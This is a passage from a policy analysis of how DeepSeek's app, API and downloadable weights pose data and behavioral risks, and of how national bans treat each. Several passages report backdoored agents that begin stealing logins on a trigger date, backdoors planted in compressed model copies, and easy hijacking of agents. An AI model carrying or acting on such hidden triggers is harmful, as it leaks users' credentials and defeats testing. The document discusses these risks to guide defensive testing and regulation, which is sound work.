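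A safe weights file can still come with unsafe code. Some models have unusual designs and need their own Python code to run, which is why R1's official configuration prompts users to allow outside code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74% of the total. If the user allows it, this code runs with the same access to the computer as any other Python program the user starts.

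In May 2026, an attacker used such a script to spread malware through a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter on Hugging Face. Users who followed the instructions ran the script, which downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the fake copy had about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though the attacker almost certainly inflated the number. HiddenLayer found a nearly identical script in six other repositories, including one named after DeepSeek V4 Pro and two named after Qwen models. Someone looking for DeepSeek's model could have downloaded malware from a person with no known connection to DeepSeek.

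The danger from this malware comes from the software around the weights, so it isn't a behavioral risk, even though the malware would run just as well in the basement. If someone copied the same weights into a safetensors file and left out the script, the malware would be gone and the model would give the same answers as before. The office can avoid most of the danger by downloading from the developer's official account, choosing a data-only format, reading any extra code and loading the model on an isolated machine that holds no passwords.

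### Foreign weights on a domestic server

If an American cloud company hosts DeepSeek's weights, DeepSeek no longer has access to the office's letters, but the model is still biased. The office needs a contract with the host to protect its data, and it needs to run its own tests of the model's behavior.

Those tests have to cover the product the office uses. Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without saying that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot confirmed the connection in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company. A Cursor employee said that the Chinese model accounted for only about a quarter of the pretraining and that Composer 2 got different benchmark results, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding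 model* (2026). Tests of Kimi K2.5 might therefore not describe Composer 2 accurately, and Cursor's customers didn't know at first that those tests were relevant.

### Tools that hide where prompts go

Just as Cursor's customers didn't know whose model they were using, users of other tools don't know where their data goes. In *MaliciousCorgi*, the security company Koi found that AI coding extensions with about 1.5 million users copied the full contents of every file a programmer opened, along with every edit. The extensions' server could also make them collect up to 50 more files. They sent the data to China, according to Schneier's *AI Coding Assistants Secretly Copying All Code to China* (2026). The extensions worked as advertised, so programmers had little reason to suspect them.

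Well-known companies' tools can also send more than users expect. ByteDance's coding tool Trae kept sending the company system and project information after users switched off data collection, according to the OECD's *ByteDance AI Coding Tool Trae IDE Secretly Collects User Data Despite Opt-Outs* (2025), a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents. Chaser Systems' *What data do coding agents send and where to* describes a test of Junie, JetBrains' coding assistant. The tester selected Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but Junie first sent a prompt to OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to summarize the task.

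The harm in such cases is a data risk. It would end if the same model ran on the user's own machine and nothing else sent the data out, but it would continue if the foreign service used other weights. The risk is difficult to avoid because the user doesn't know that a foreign service is involved.

Harmonic Security's *DeepSeek* (2025) calls blocking deepseek.com a "fairly obvious step" for companies. But blocking the site on an office network doesn't stop a supplier from passing prompts on to DeepSeek from the supplier's own servers. In the Junie test, all prompts went first to a JetBrains address, so an office firewall would have shown only that connection. To know where its prompts go after that, a company needs the supplier to list every business that receives them and to promise in the contract not to add others without notice.

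### A hosted model that changes overnight

Suppose the office tests DeepSeek's app in March and finds that it summarizes letters about vigils accurately. In April, DeepSeek replaces the model, and the summaries start leaving out what happened in 1989. DeepSeek does not promise to announce every change, so the clerks might never hear about the new model.

The clerks would be relying on a worse model because DeepSeek controls the server. If the office had kept running the old weights on its own computers, its summaries would not have changed. If DeepSeek's servers ran Llama, DeepSeek could replace that model overnight too. The answers to both questions indicate that the problem comes from the service, even if no additional data reaches China.

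Some resellers secretly pass requests to a cheaper model and also sell records of their customers' prompts, so a customer could get a worse model and lose private data in the same transaction. The German research center CISPA found an example of such substitution when it tested an unofficial service that claimed to offer Google's Gemini 2.5. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that the service answered 37% of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 83.82% for the model on Google's own API.

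A small change is harder to notice than a gap that large. Suppose an update damages one summary in 50. If the office reran the same 100 sample letters every week, each run would have about an 87% chance of including at least one damaged summary. Someone would have to compare the summaries with the letters rather than with earlier summaries, because a model's wording varies even when nobody has changed the model. The office could also ask for a version that the provider promises not to alter.

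If the office downloads the weights, it can record the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, and use it to confirm that the file hasn't changed. The model's behavior could still change. The *SilentCall* agents would have passed any ordinary test in 2025 and begun stealing login details on January 1, 2026, with the same weights, so the office should include future dates in its tests. It should also test the exact copy it plans to run. Many people use compressed versions made by someone other than the model's developer, and Pallakonda and colleagues point out that whoever makes such a version could add a backdoor.

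### Where the distinction breaks down

| Case | Data risk | Behavioral risk | Control that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted agent with email and web access | Yes, if it can send data out | Yes, hijacking or a backdoor can start the leak | Restrict outgoing connections and access to files, check tool calls |
| Local model writes insecure code | Yes, once the program is in use | Yes | Review and test the code before release |
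| Malware in a model file or loading code | Yes, the malware can steal data | No, the weights are not the cause | Use official sources and data-only formats, read extra code, load in isolation |
| Domestic cloud hosts foreign weights | From the host, not the developer | Yes | Contract with the host, tests of the finished product |
| Tool secretly uses a foreign API | Yes | Depends on the model behind it | Contract that names every recipient, limits on outgoing traffic |
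| Hosted model changes overnight | No new data risk | Yes, though the service is the cause | Fixed version or own copy, repeated tests |

The two questions trace a harm to either the service or the weights. This matches the division between data and behavior only if the service just collects data and the model just answers prompts. An altered chat template fits neither category, because it is outside the weights but changes the model's behavior on any server that uses it.

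The word "backdoor" can mean a data risk in software or a hidden behavior in a model's weights, which adds to the confusion. In 2026, China's National Vulnerability Database used it in the first sense when it warned of "security backdoor vulnerabilities" in Claude Code, a coding tool made by the U.S. company Anthropic. The complaint was that the tool could send users' location and identity to remote servers without their consent, according to Tom's Hardware's *China alleges that Claude Code contains backdoors, calls mechanism 'a serious threat'*.

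Around the same time, users discovered that Claude Code had been checking whether people who connected through a proxy, an intermediate server, appeared to be in China or to have links to a Chinese AI lab. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that the tool recorded the result in barely visible changes to the instructions it sent to the model. Anthropic said it would remove the feature. There is no sign that the marked users got worse answers, but a company that knows who is asking could give selected customers a different model or different instructions. If DeepSeek did this to the permit office, an outside laboratory testing the app from its own account would probably miss it. A model running in the basement receives no account or device data unless the office's own software supplies it, so it could single out the office only through clues in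 the prompts.

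## Rules that name an app or online service

Governments' fastest response to DeepSeek was to name its app or online service and tell someone to stop offering it, to stop using it, or to treat it as a threat. Most of these rules date from the first half of 2025. Privacy regulators tried to protect everyone in their country, while other authorities limited what public employees could do on official devices and networks. Nearly all of them gave reasons related to data. It is often less clear whether "DeepSeek" in these rules also means a copy of the weights on a government office's own server, or one that an American cloud company runs. A few authorities settled this in their definitions, but most did not.

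### Italy's order against the DeepSeek service

Italy's data protection authority wrote to DeepSeek on January 28, 2025, to ask how it handled personal data. DeepSeek answered the next day that the GDPR did not apply to it. It said it had not entered the Italian market, had no plans to, and had removed its app from the Italian app stores. When the authority checked on January 30, the app was gone from the stores, but the website still worked and existing users could log in.

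In its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali ordered two DeepSeek companies to "definitively limit" their processing of the personal data of people in Italy "in the context of the DeepSeek service". Under the GDPR, the power to limit processing extends to a complete ban. The order describes the service as the app, the website, software and related services, which probably includes the API. If DeepSeek ignores the order, it faces fines and a possible criminal penalty.

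The authority's reasons all concern data. DeepSeek had not given a legal basis for each use of the data, its privacy policy was incomplete and only in English, it had no EU representative, and it had not properly answered the authority's questions. The authority treated storage in China as a breach of the GDPR's security rules and did not rely on the rules about transfers, so it avoided the dispute over whether collecting data directly from users counts as a transfer.

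The order limits only what the two DeepSeek companies do with data. It doesn't cover a hospital in Milan that runs R1 on its own server, because neither company processes the patients' data. For the same reason, it doesn't cover a copy on an American company's cloud. The order's use of the word "software" doesn't extend it to downloaded weights.

Christakis reported in early 2026 that the ban was still in force. The ban binds DeepSeek and not its users, so a clerk in Milan who reached the website would not violate it. The clerk's office would still be responsible under the GDPR for any residents' letters it sent to DeepSeek.

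### South Korea's suspension of downloads

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission recommended that DeepSeek "temporarily suspend the service first" and then fix it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* (2025). The Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) reports that DeepSeek agreed and that its apps disappeared from the Korean versions of Apple's and Google's stores on the evening of February 15. The suspension stopped downloads, but the website was still accessible, according to GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*. The commission complained that the app "lacked transparency about third-party data transfers" and might collect too much personal information.

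According to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), the commission found in April that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to the operator of ByteDance's cloud platform, along with the kind of device data NowSecure had noticed. DeepSeek said it used the operator's cloud services to fix security weaknesses and improve the app. The commission replied that this did not require sending prompts, and confirmed that DeepSeek had blocked the transfers since April 10.

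The commission estimated that information from about 1.5 million users may have gone abroad improperly during the app's month on the market. The app had roughly 50,000 users a day, and 50,000 times 30 is 1.5 million, so the estimate may count each daily user 30 times.

The commission then recommended that DeepSeek establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, delete the prompts it had already passed on and be more open with users. DeepSeek had lacked safeguards for children under 14, so it also added age checks, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). On April 28 it published a privacy policy in Korean and downloads resumed, although it had accepted only part of the recommendations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

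None of these reported changes altered how the model answers. The commission had no objection in principle to people running the weights themselves. Its chairperson called the use of open-source models "something to be encouraged", provided agencies watched for security problems, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Goh Hak-su, Head of the KBO Committee, "DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws..."*. The foreign, trade and defense ministries blocked DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025. The Korea Times reported that they too were worried about data collection and leaks.

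### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

On May 6, 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German app stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did none of these. On June 27, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

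Such a report leaves the decision to the two companies, which "must now review the notice in a timely manner" (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). They decided not to remove the app.

Kamp argued that Chinese authorities have extensive access to data held by Chinese companies, and that DeepSeek had no convincing evidence that it protected German users' data to the EU's standard. Both reasons concern only data. The notice was narrower than those reasons, because it covered only the apps in Apple's and Google's stores. If the two companies had removed the apps, Germans could still have used DeepSeek's website, and German businesses could still have used its API. The notice did not affect the weights, which people download from other sites.

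The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* argues that this method would make Apple and Google the judges of complicated privacy disputes, and that a non-binding notice could make an app illegal in one EU country while it remained acceptable in another. The objection is fair, and the case that a transfer had occurred was already doubtful. But DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU and had ignored Kamp's request, so the app stores were the only companies Kamp could easily reach.

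### Australia's ban and its exception for local models

Australia's direction of February 4, 2025, applies only to government systems, not private devices. It requires federal agencies to block access to "DeepSeek products, applications and web services", stop staff from installing or using them, and remove any they find, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*. The department's secretary, Stephanie Foster, justified the direction by citing DeepSeek's "extensive collection of data" and the exposure of that data to "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government". InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* reports that only agencies with national security or regulatory functions can seek an exemption, a stricter test than Australia set for TikTok in 2023.

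The word "products" could easily include the weights, but two states that adopted the federal position published a definition that leaves them out. A South Australian Government ruling that applied from February 5, 2025, and the Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* contain the same sentence, which excludes open-source language models if "the entire codebase is available for inspection", the agency runs the model locally on a government system, and "appropriate mitigations are in place". The identical wording suggests that both states took it from the federal direction.

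The phrase "entire codebase" doesn't fit a language model well. DeepSeek publishes R1's weights and software to run them, but not its training data, and nobody can inspect billions of weights as they would inspect code. The states probably meant the published files, because a reading strict enough to exclude R1 would also exclude most leading models.

An American cloud company's copy of R1 is probably still banned. The definition includes anything that DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly", which could cover access resold by another company, and a commercial cloud is unlikely to count as a local government system. A department that installs the model itself on rented machines has a better case that the ban doesn't apply.

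Neither state specifies the mitigations a local model needs. Victoria lists precautions for the few employees who may use the app itself. They must use a separate device that cannot reach official information, sign in with a generic email address and enter only public information. These steps protect data and accounts but do not include checking the model's answers. An agency could test a local copy for insecure code or hijacking and count that as a mitigation, but the definition does not require it.

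South Australia's ruling generally doesn't restrict personal devices, but it requires agencies to tell employees not to use DeepSeek for government work or put government information into its apps. A clerk who finds the basement model slow and pastes a letter into the app at home would be violating that instruction.

In October 2025, Foster issued a further direction requiring agencies to remove everything on a central Deny List by the month's end. Her reasons this time were "foreign interference, espionage and sabotage", according to Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* (2025). Sabotage could come from a model's behavior as well as from a data leak. iTnews' *Home Affairs streamlines risk vetting for gov tech suppliers* describes one entry on the list as an AI product built on DeepSeek's open-source model. This may be a loose description of DeepSeek's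 chatbot, but if it is accurate, the list could include other companies' products built on the weights. The Department of Home Affairs also still lists the February direction, so a federal agency that wants to run R1 locally should read the Deny List entry before relying on the states' definition.

### Taiwan and the American bans

Taiwan banned its government departments from using DeepSeek's services over information security risks, according to The New Daily (2025). This sounds like a rule about a hosted service and the data it receives, but the description is too brief to show whether a Taiwanese ministry may run the weights itself. That question matters more to Taiwan than to most countries, because a local copy would keep any trained tendency to repeat Beijing's position on the island's status.

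Virginia's Executive Order 46, signed on February 11, 2025, bans DeepSeek's AI from state employees' work devices and the state's wireless networks. It also bars contractors from downloading or using it on equipment the state owns or leases, according to Inside Global Tech. The network ban applies to everyone, including visitors using their own laptops.

The order depends on who owns the equipment and the network, so it misses some of the data it is presumably meant to protect. A contractor using its own laptop and internet connection could paste residents' letters into DeepSeek's app without breaking any of the three prohibitions. A NASA memo of January 31, 2025, avoids this gap by prohibiting the use of DeepSeek "with NASA's data and information" as well as on government devices and networks.

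"DeepSeek's AI" is also a broad phrase. Someone who copies R1 from Hugging Face onto a state server has, on an ordinary reading, downloaded DeepSeek's AI. An employee who opens an American cloud company's copy on a state laptop is arguably using it. DeepSeek would receive no data in either case. Virginia's order may therefore prohibit a private copy on a state server while allowing a contractor to send state data to China. Governors can also rescind executive orders, and Virginia elected a new governor in November 2025, so a state office should confirm that the order is still in effect.

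Other American bans from the same weeks vary in how well the reason fits the scope:

| Issuer | Reason given | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | "data-harvesting AI" | AI applications affiliated with China, on state devices |
| New York | Foreign surveillance and censorship | DeepSeek's application on state devices and networks |
| US Navy | Security and ethical concerns about the model's "origin and usage" | The model "in any capacity", including personal use |

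Texas bans apps because of concerns about data, so its rule suits its reason. The Florida Department of Financial Services' *Chief Financial Officer Directive 2025-01* (2025) likewise justifies its measures with a long list of what DeepSeek collects, from dates of birth to keystroke patterns. New York's reasons include censorship, but CAISI's tests found censorship in the weights, so banning the application does not address it in copies that run elsewhere. The Navy objected to the model's origin and told its personnel not to download, install or use it. That wording covers a self-hosted copy and probably one on an American cloud.

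### Section 6604 and intelligence systems

Congress used much narrower wording in the defense act for fiscal 2026. Section 6604 is titled "Prohibition on use of DeepSeek on intelligence community systems", but the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* requires the Director of National Intelligence to write standards rather than imposing a ban itself. The standards must require the removal of any "covered application" from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors run for them. They must also include exceptions for research and national security purposes, with measures to reduce the risk.

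The Director had 60 days from the act's passage in December 2025, so the standards were due in February 2026. It is not publicly clear whether they exist, and intelligence agencies do not always publish such documents.

A covered application is "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service", so DeepSeek could not escape the rule by renaming its app. But a file of weights is neither an application nor a service, so a copy that an agency runs itself seems to fall outside the definition. An American cloud company's copy also seems to fall outside it, because that company's service is not a successor to DeepSeek's.

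Many national security systems handle classified information, and agencies generally keep classified networks apart from the public internet, so an app that depends on a server in China would not work on them. A DeepSeek model would more likely reach such a network if someone copied in the weights or installed a product containing them, and the definition mentions neither. Section 6604 gives no reasons, but it would make the most sense as a way to keep data from leaving systems connected to the internet. Section 1532 of the same act names the developer instead.

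### The Czech warning

The *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) separates the service from the weights more clearly than any of the other rules. NÚKIB, the Czech cyber security agency, issued it on July 9, 2025. It covers DeepSeek's applications, websites and web services, "including application programming interfaces", on devices that connect to critical infrastructure and other important information systems.

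NÚKIB's warning explicitly exempts DeepSeek's open-source language models if the user runs them "locally without the ability to communicate with servers used by" DeepSeek or its affiliates. This is almost the same as asking whether a harm would remain if the model ran on a machine the developer cannot reach. NÚKIB considers what the model can connect to as well as where it runs, while the Australian states consider only where it runs.

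The exemption follows from NÚKIB's reasons. The agency says its main concerns are poor data protection, the collection of details that could identify people, and China's legal and political environment. Besides the National Intelligence Law, it cites Chinese rules from 2021 that require technology makers to report security flaws to a ministry within two days. The ministry passes these reports to China's Ministry of State Security, and the makers are not allowed to tell foreign organizations about the flaws. Chinese intelligence could therefore learn of a flaw in DeepSeek's app before its users do.

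NÚKIB also examined the Android app, which NowSecure's work on the iPhone version did not cover. It reports that the app fails to check the certificates that identify genuine servers, so an attacker could impersonate one and collect passwords. Other specialists can test this finding. NÚKIB's judgment that China is "highly likely" to use DeepSeek's products for intelligence work is harder to assess, because the warning rests partly on classified information. The agency points to a Chinese group that had been attacking a Foreign Ministry network since 2022. This is good evidence that China spies on the Czech state, but it does not implicate DeepSeek.

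The warning also describes the model's behavior, citing its refusals to discuss Tiananmen Square and its support for the Chinese Communist Party's position on Taiwan. But NÚKIB introduces this passage as "beyond the justification for this warning". The warning's scope matches its stated reason, since it exempts local copies even though they would keep the same slant. In discussing the API, NÚKIB notes that people may not realize another company's application relies on DeepSeek, and that both data collection and pro-Chinese answers can spread this way.

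The exemption is harder to satisfy than its wording suggests. A basement server with an ordinary internet connection is able to contact DeepSeek even if it never does. Since the office cannot know every server that DeepSeek and its affiliates use, it would need a firewall that allows only necessary connections, which also limits leaks through agents. An office that blocked only DeepSeek's known addresses could technically satisfy the exemption but remain exposed to a backdoor that sends files to somebody else.

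The warning probably does not cover a copy hosted by an American cloud company such as Microsoft. It applies to products "provided by" DeepSeek or related companies, and Microsoft is not one. DeepSeek would also receive none of the prompts. This case is less clear, however, because "locally" is an odd description of a model in Microsoft's data center, and a cautious lawyer might want NÚKIB to confirm that the copy is outside the warning.

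The warning requires organizations under the Czech cyber security law to rate the threat as "High" in their risk assessments and choose suitable measures, but it is not a legal ban. The government banned any DeepSeek products in the state administration on the same day, according to Radio Prague International's *Cyber Office warns against using products from Chinese company DeepSeek*. It is unclear whether that ban includes the warning's exemption, so a Czech ministry cannot rely on the warning alone. Charles University copied the exemption into its own rules, which ban DeepSeek's services for work on university devices and on private devices connected to its network.

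### The permit office under each rule

The answers for copies of the weights vary more than the similar-sounding bans would suggest.

| Rule | Self-hosted copy | US cloud company's copy | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order | Not covered | Not covered | In force in early 2026 |
| South Korea's suspension | Not covered | Not covered | Downloads resumed April 28, 2025 |
| Berlin's notice | Not covered | Not covered | Apple and Google declined to act |
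| Australia's direction | Not covered if local and with mitigations, under two states' definition | Probably covered | Still listed, Deny List added October 2025 |
| Taiwan's ban | Unclear | Unclear | In place by February 2025 |
| Virginia's order | Probably covered | Probably covered | Signed February 2025 |
| Section 6604 | Apparently not covered | Apparently not covered | Enacted, standards due February 2026 |
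| Czech warning | Not covered if it cannot contact DeepSeek | Probably not covered | Issued July 2025 |

If the permit office belonged to the South Australian government, its technicians would have to block DeepSeek's app and website, so staff could no longer send the letter about the ramp to China from a work computer. The ruling would still let the office run R1 in the basement with suitable precautions. R1's summary of the other letter might then leave out what the vigil commemorates, even though the office had complied with the ruling.

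A state permit office in Virginia might have to delete the copy of DeepSeek's model in its basement, even though that copy sends nothing to DeepSeek. An outside firm that summarizes letters for the office on the firm's own computers could keep using the DeepSeek app unless the office added a restriction to the firm's contract.

In Prague, the answer depends first on whether the permit system is important enough to fall under the cyber security law. If it is, the warning also covers a supplier's assistant that passes letters to DeepSeek's API. The office would have to ask the supplier where the prompts go, because the clerks couldn't tell from their screens.

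The clerks could also replace DeepSeek's app with Moonshot's Kimi. If Moonshot handled the letters in China, the family would be no better protected. Texas's ban covers other AI applications affiliated with China. A further NÚKIB warning, issued on September 3, 2025, instead addresses any transfer of system or user data to China or to companies based there. It names no AI product, and it would apply to the letters whichever Chinese app the clerks chose.

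## Rules that name a developer and everything built on its models

Blocking DeepSeek's app or website does not affect the copies of its weights on other people's computers. Two American rules cover those copies by naming the model's developer. Section 1532 of the defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the military and its contractors to stop using any AI that DeepSeek developed. An order that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published in October 2026 requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built with them.

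Under either rule, an office has to remove R1 even if it runs the model on a server with no internet connection. The rules are harder to apply when another company has retrained DeepSeek's weights, or when DeepSeek has retrained someone else's.

### What Section 1532 prohibits

Section 1532 is worded much more broadly than Section 6604 of the same act, which covers only DeepSeek's application and service on intelligence systems. AGORA's text of *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* defines "covered artificial intelligence" as any artificial intelligence, "or successor artificial intelligence", that DeepSeek developed. The definition also includes AI from High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, and from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20%. If DeepSeek's researchers started a new company with High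 Flyer's money, the ban would cover that company's models too.

The Secretary of Defense had 30 days from the act's passage in December 2025 to require the removal of this AI from the department's systems and devices. The definition depends on who developed the AI, so it applies whether or not any prompts go to China. The Army would have to delete a copy of R1 from its own server. A copy hosted by an American cloud company is also AI that DeepSeek developed, although lawyers could dispute whether a model on that company's machines is on a department system.

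Contractors may not use DeepSeek's AI "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the department. Unlike Virginia's order, which depends on who owns the equipment and the network, this ban depends on what the work is for. If an engineering firm is designing a pier for the Navy and a bridge for a city, its engineers may ask DeepSeek's app about the bridge but not about the pier, even at home on a private phone. A firm that gives all its staff the same AI assistant would find that distinction hard to enforce and might prefer to drop DeepSeek entirely.

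Section 1532 gives no reasons for the ban. The ban's scope would fit a concern about either data or behavior, since removing DeepSeek's AI stops prompts from going to the company's servers and also removes whatever DeepSeek trained into the weights. But the ban does not cover other models on Chinese services. If a Chinese cloud company hosted Meta's Llama, Section 1532 would not stop prompts from going to that company, because DeepSeek did not develop Llama. Other American rules do restrict some Chinese suppliers, including Huawei.

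The Secretary can waive the bans case by case for scientifically valid research, for testing and analysis needed for national security, for military operations such as counterterrorism, and for mission-critical functions. The Secretary must then take the steps he considers necessary to reduce the risk. The testing waiver matters because the military must run R1 to search it for backdoors or learn what an attacker could do with it.

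### The weaker rule for other Chinese developers

Section 1532 also deals with "covered artificial intelligence companies". A company that produces or provides AI models or applications qualifies if it is domiciled in a covered nation (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), or if a covered nation owns, controls or influences it and nothing limits that influence. It also qualifies if it is on the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List or the Pentagon's Section 1260H list, which names companies that the Pentagon links to China's military.

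In June 2026, the Pentagon added some companies to the 1260H list and removed others. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the list as mainly a disclosure requirement, though it may lead to action by other agencies. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, probably doesn't need to be on either list to qualify. It likely counts as domiciled in China because its headquarters are in Hangzhou, although its parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands.

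For these companies, the Secretary only had to "consider issuing" guidance to remove AI that he "determines poses a risk to national security", so he could have complied without issuing any guidance.

| | AI developed by DeepSeek or High Flyer | AI developed by other covered companies |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department systems | The Secretary must require its removal | The Secretary must consider guidance to remove it |
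| Contractors | May not use it for defense contracts | May use it unless the Secretary issues guidance against it |
| Waivers | Available case by case | Available case by case |

AGORA publishes the full text, but its summary describes a ban on AI from covered companies without mentioning that the Secretary has a choice. Several law-firm summaries and a congressional research brief also present the provision as a flat ban. A defense supplier that relied on one of these summaries might spend months removing Qwen from its products when the statute doesn't require it.

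Guidance from the Secretary would bind contractors, so before using Qwen for defense work, a supplier should ask its contracting officer whether the Secretary has issued any and which products it names. The supplier should also check the defense act for fiscal 2027, since Congress passes a new one each year and could turn the duty to consider into a duty to ban.

### The supply-chain statute behind the DHS order

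DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act grew out of a 2017 DHS directive that barred agencies from using products from Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The act created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, where officials from several agencies decide whether a supplier or product endangers federal systems.

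Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains how these orders are issued. People inside or outside the federal government can refer a supplier to the council, which reviews public and nonpublic information. The council can then recommend exclusion, which stops agencies from buying a product, or removal, which requires them to take out products they already have. DHS decides whether to issue the order for civilian agencies, the Defense Department decides for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence decides for the intelligence agencies. A company named in an order has only limited ways to challenge it.

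The first order, in September 2025, excluded the Swiss cybersecurity company Acronis from intelligence agencies' purchases. The government can also use the statute against American companies. In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain, relying on a broad reading of the statute, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. That ruling would probably make a court challenge by DeepSeek harder.

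Rules that name a supplier worked well for antivirus software. These programs can read almost every file on a computer and regularly download updates from their maker, so removing them also ends the maker's access. A downloaded copy of R1 receives no updates from DeepSeek and can run without any connection to the company, so removing it can protect an agency only from what is already in the model's files.

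### The order's reasons and its scope

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01. The order is dated July 24, 2026, and appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on October 20 (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026). *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates Mullin's letter to June 26. July is more likely, since the Associated Press report in ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) also dates the order to late July.

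Mullin gave agencies two instructions, both effective immediately. They had to exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from procurement, including from lists of approved products and online marketplaces. They also had to remove those products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", unless they sought an exception. In Bot Mutiny's account, only the removal instruction covers third-party products. This probably matters little in practice, since an agency that bought one would presumably have to remove it immediately.

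Mullin wrote that DeepSeek's models "present multiple threat vectors". Most of the specific dangers he listed come from DeepSeek's service:

| Reason in the order | Source of the danger | Does it apply to a copy on the agency's own server? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the state has wide access to companies' systems | Service | No |
| Accounts on DeepSeek-hosted versions collect personal details and may track users | Service | No |
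| Prompts may carry sensitive information to China | Service | No, if the server cannot send data out |
| The iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities | App | No |
| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | Model files or weights | Yes |

Concerns about servers, accounts and prompts would justify blocking DeepSeek's app, website and API, and removing another company's product if it sent prompts to DeepSeek. Mullin warned that sensitive data could reach China if "government employees or vendors" used DeepSeek's applications, and a vendor's assistant that relied on the API would create that problem. The complaint about the iPhone app rests at least partly on NowSecure's analysis, which was more than a year old by then and does not cover the weights.

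Only the last reason could justify removing R1 from an isolated server. Mullin wrote that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Weights are only numbers, so "malware" describes them poorly, though a download can include harmful code alongside them. "Other security vulnerabilities" could include backdoors, a tendency to write insecure code or weak resistance to hijacking. But Mullin wrote only that the models "may" contain these problems, which would be true of almost any model.

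DHS could have given a stronger reason. CAISI's 2025 tests had shown that agents based on DeepSeek's weights were much easier to hijack than American ones, and they would have the same weakness when run on an agency's own server. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Johnson reports that Mullin mentioned hijacking, weak refusals or political slant. The council may have had better unpublished evidence, since it can use nonpublic information and Mullin cited its recommendation and "affiliated evidence".

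On September 8, three US security agencies also issued an advisory accusing DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. Bot Mutiny notes that the order, which is dated earlier, does not cite the advisory. Distillation might harm the companies that built the American models, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek's model would be unsafe on a federal server.

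### What "DeepSeek implementations" could mean

The phrase about third-party products is the broadest and least precise part of the order. An "implementation" of DeepSeek most naturally means a working copy of its model, whether DeepSeek or someone else runs it. On that reading, the order would cover products that contain such a copy and products that send prompts to DeepSeek's API. These products seem to be the main target.

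But "developed using" could also cover a product that contains no DeepSeek model. A programmer who asked R1 to write part of a payroll program would have developed it using DeepSeek, even if the program contains no AI and never contacts DeepSeek. This reading has some security rationale, because CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote more insecure code when its instructions mentioned certain political subjects. However, it would be almost impossible to enforce, since an agency cannot tell from a finished program which assistant helped write it, and few suppliers keep records of this for every line of code.

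Models trained on DeepSeek's answers raise a similar problem. DeepSeek lets API customers use its outputs for distillation, so an American company could use R1 to write a million solved mathematics problems and train its own model on them. That model would contain none of DeepSeek's weights, but it might reproduce some of R1's behavior, particularly if the training data covered more than mathematics. The company would plainly have developed the model using DeepSeek, but it is less clear that DHS meant to remove such models.

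In programming, "implementation" also commonly means the code that carries out a method. DeepSeek has published code for running large models efficiently, and other developers have reused it. On this reading, software that runs Llama could fall under the order because it includes a few files from DeepSeek. Mullin's reasons don't support such a broad reading, but a supplier that wants to sign an accurate declaration needs DHS to specify what the order covers.

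### Exceptions and exempt systems

An agency can ask in writing to keep a product. It must give a "compelling justification", such as the effect on a mission-critical function or the national interest, and propose other ways to reduce the risk. DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) approves or rejects each request.

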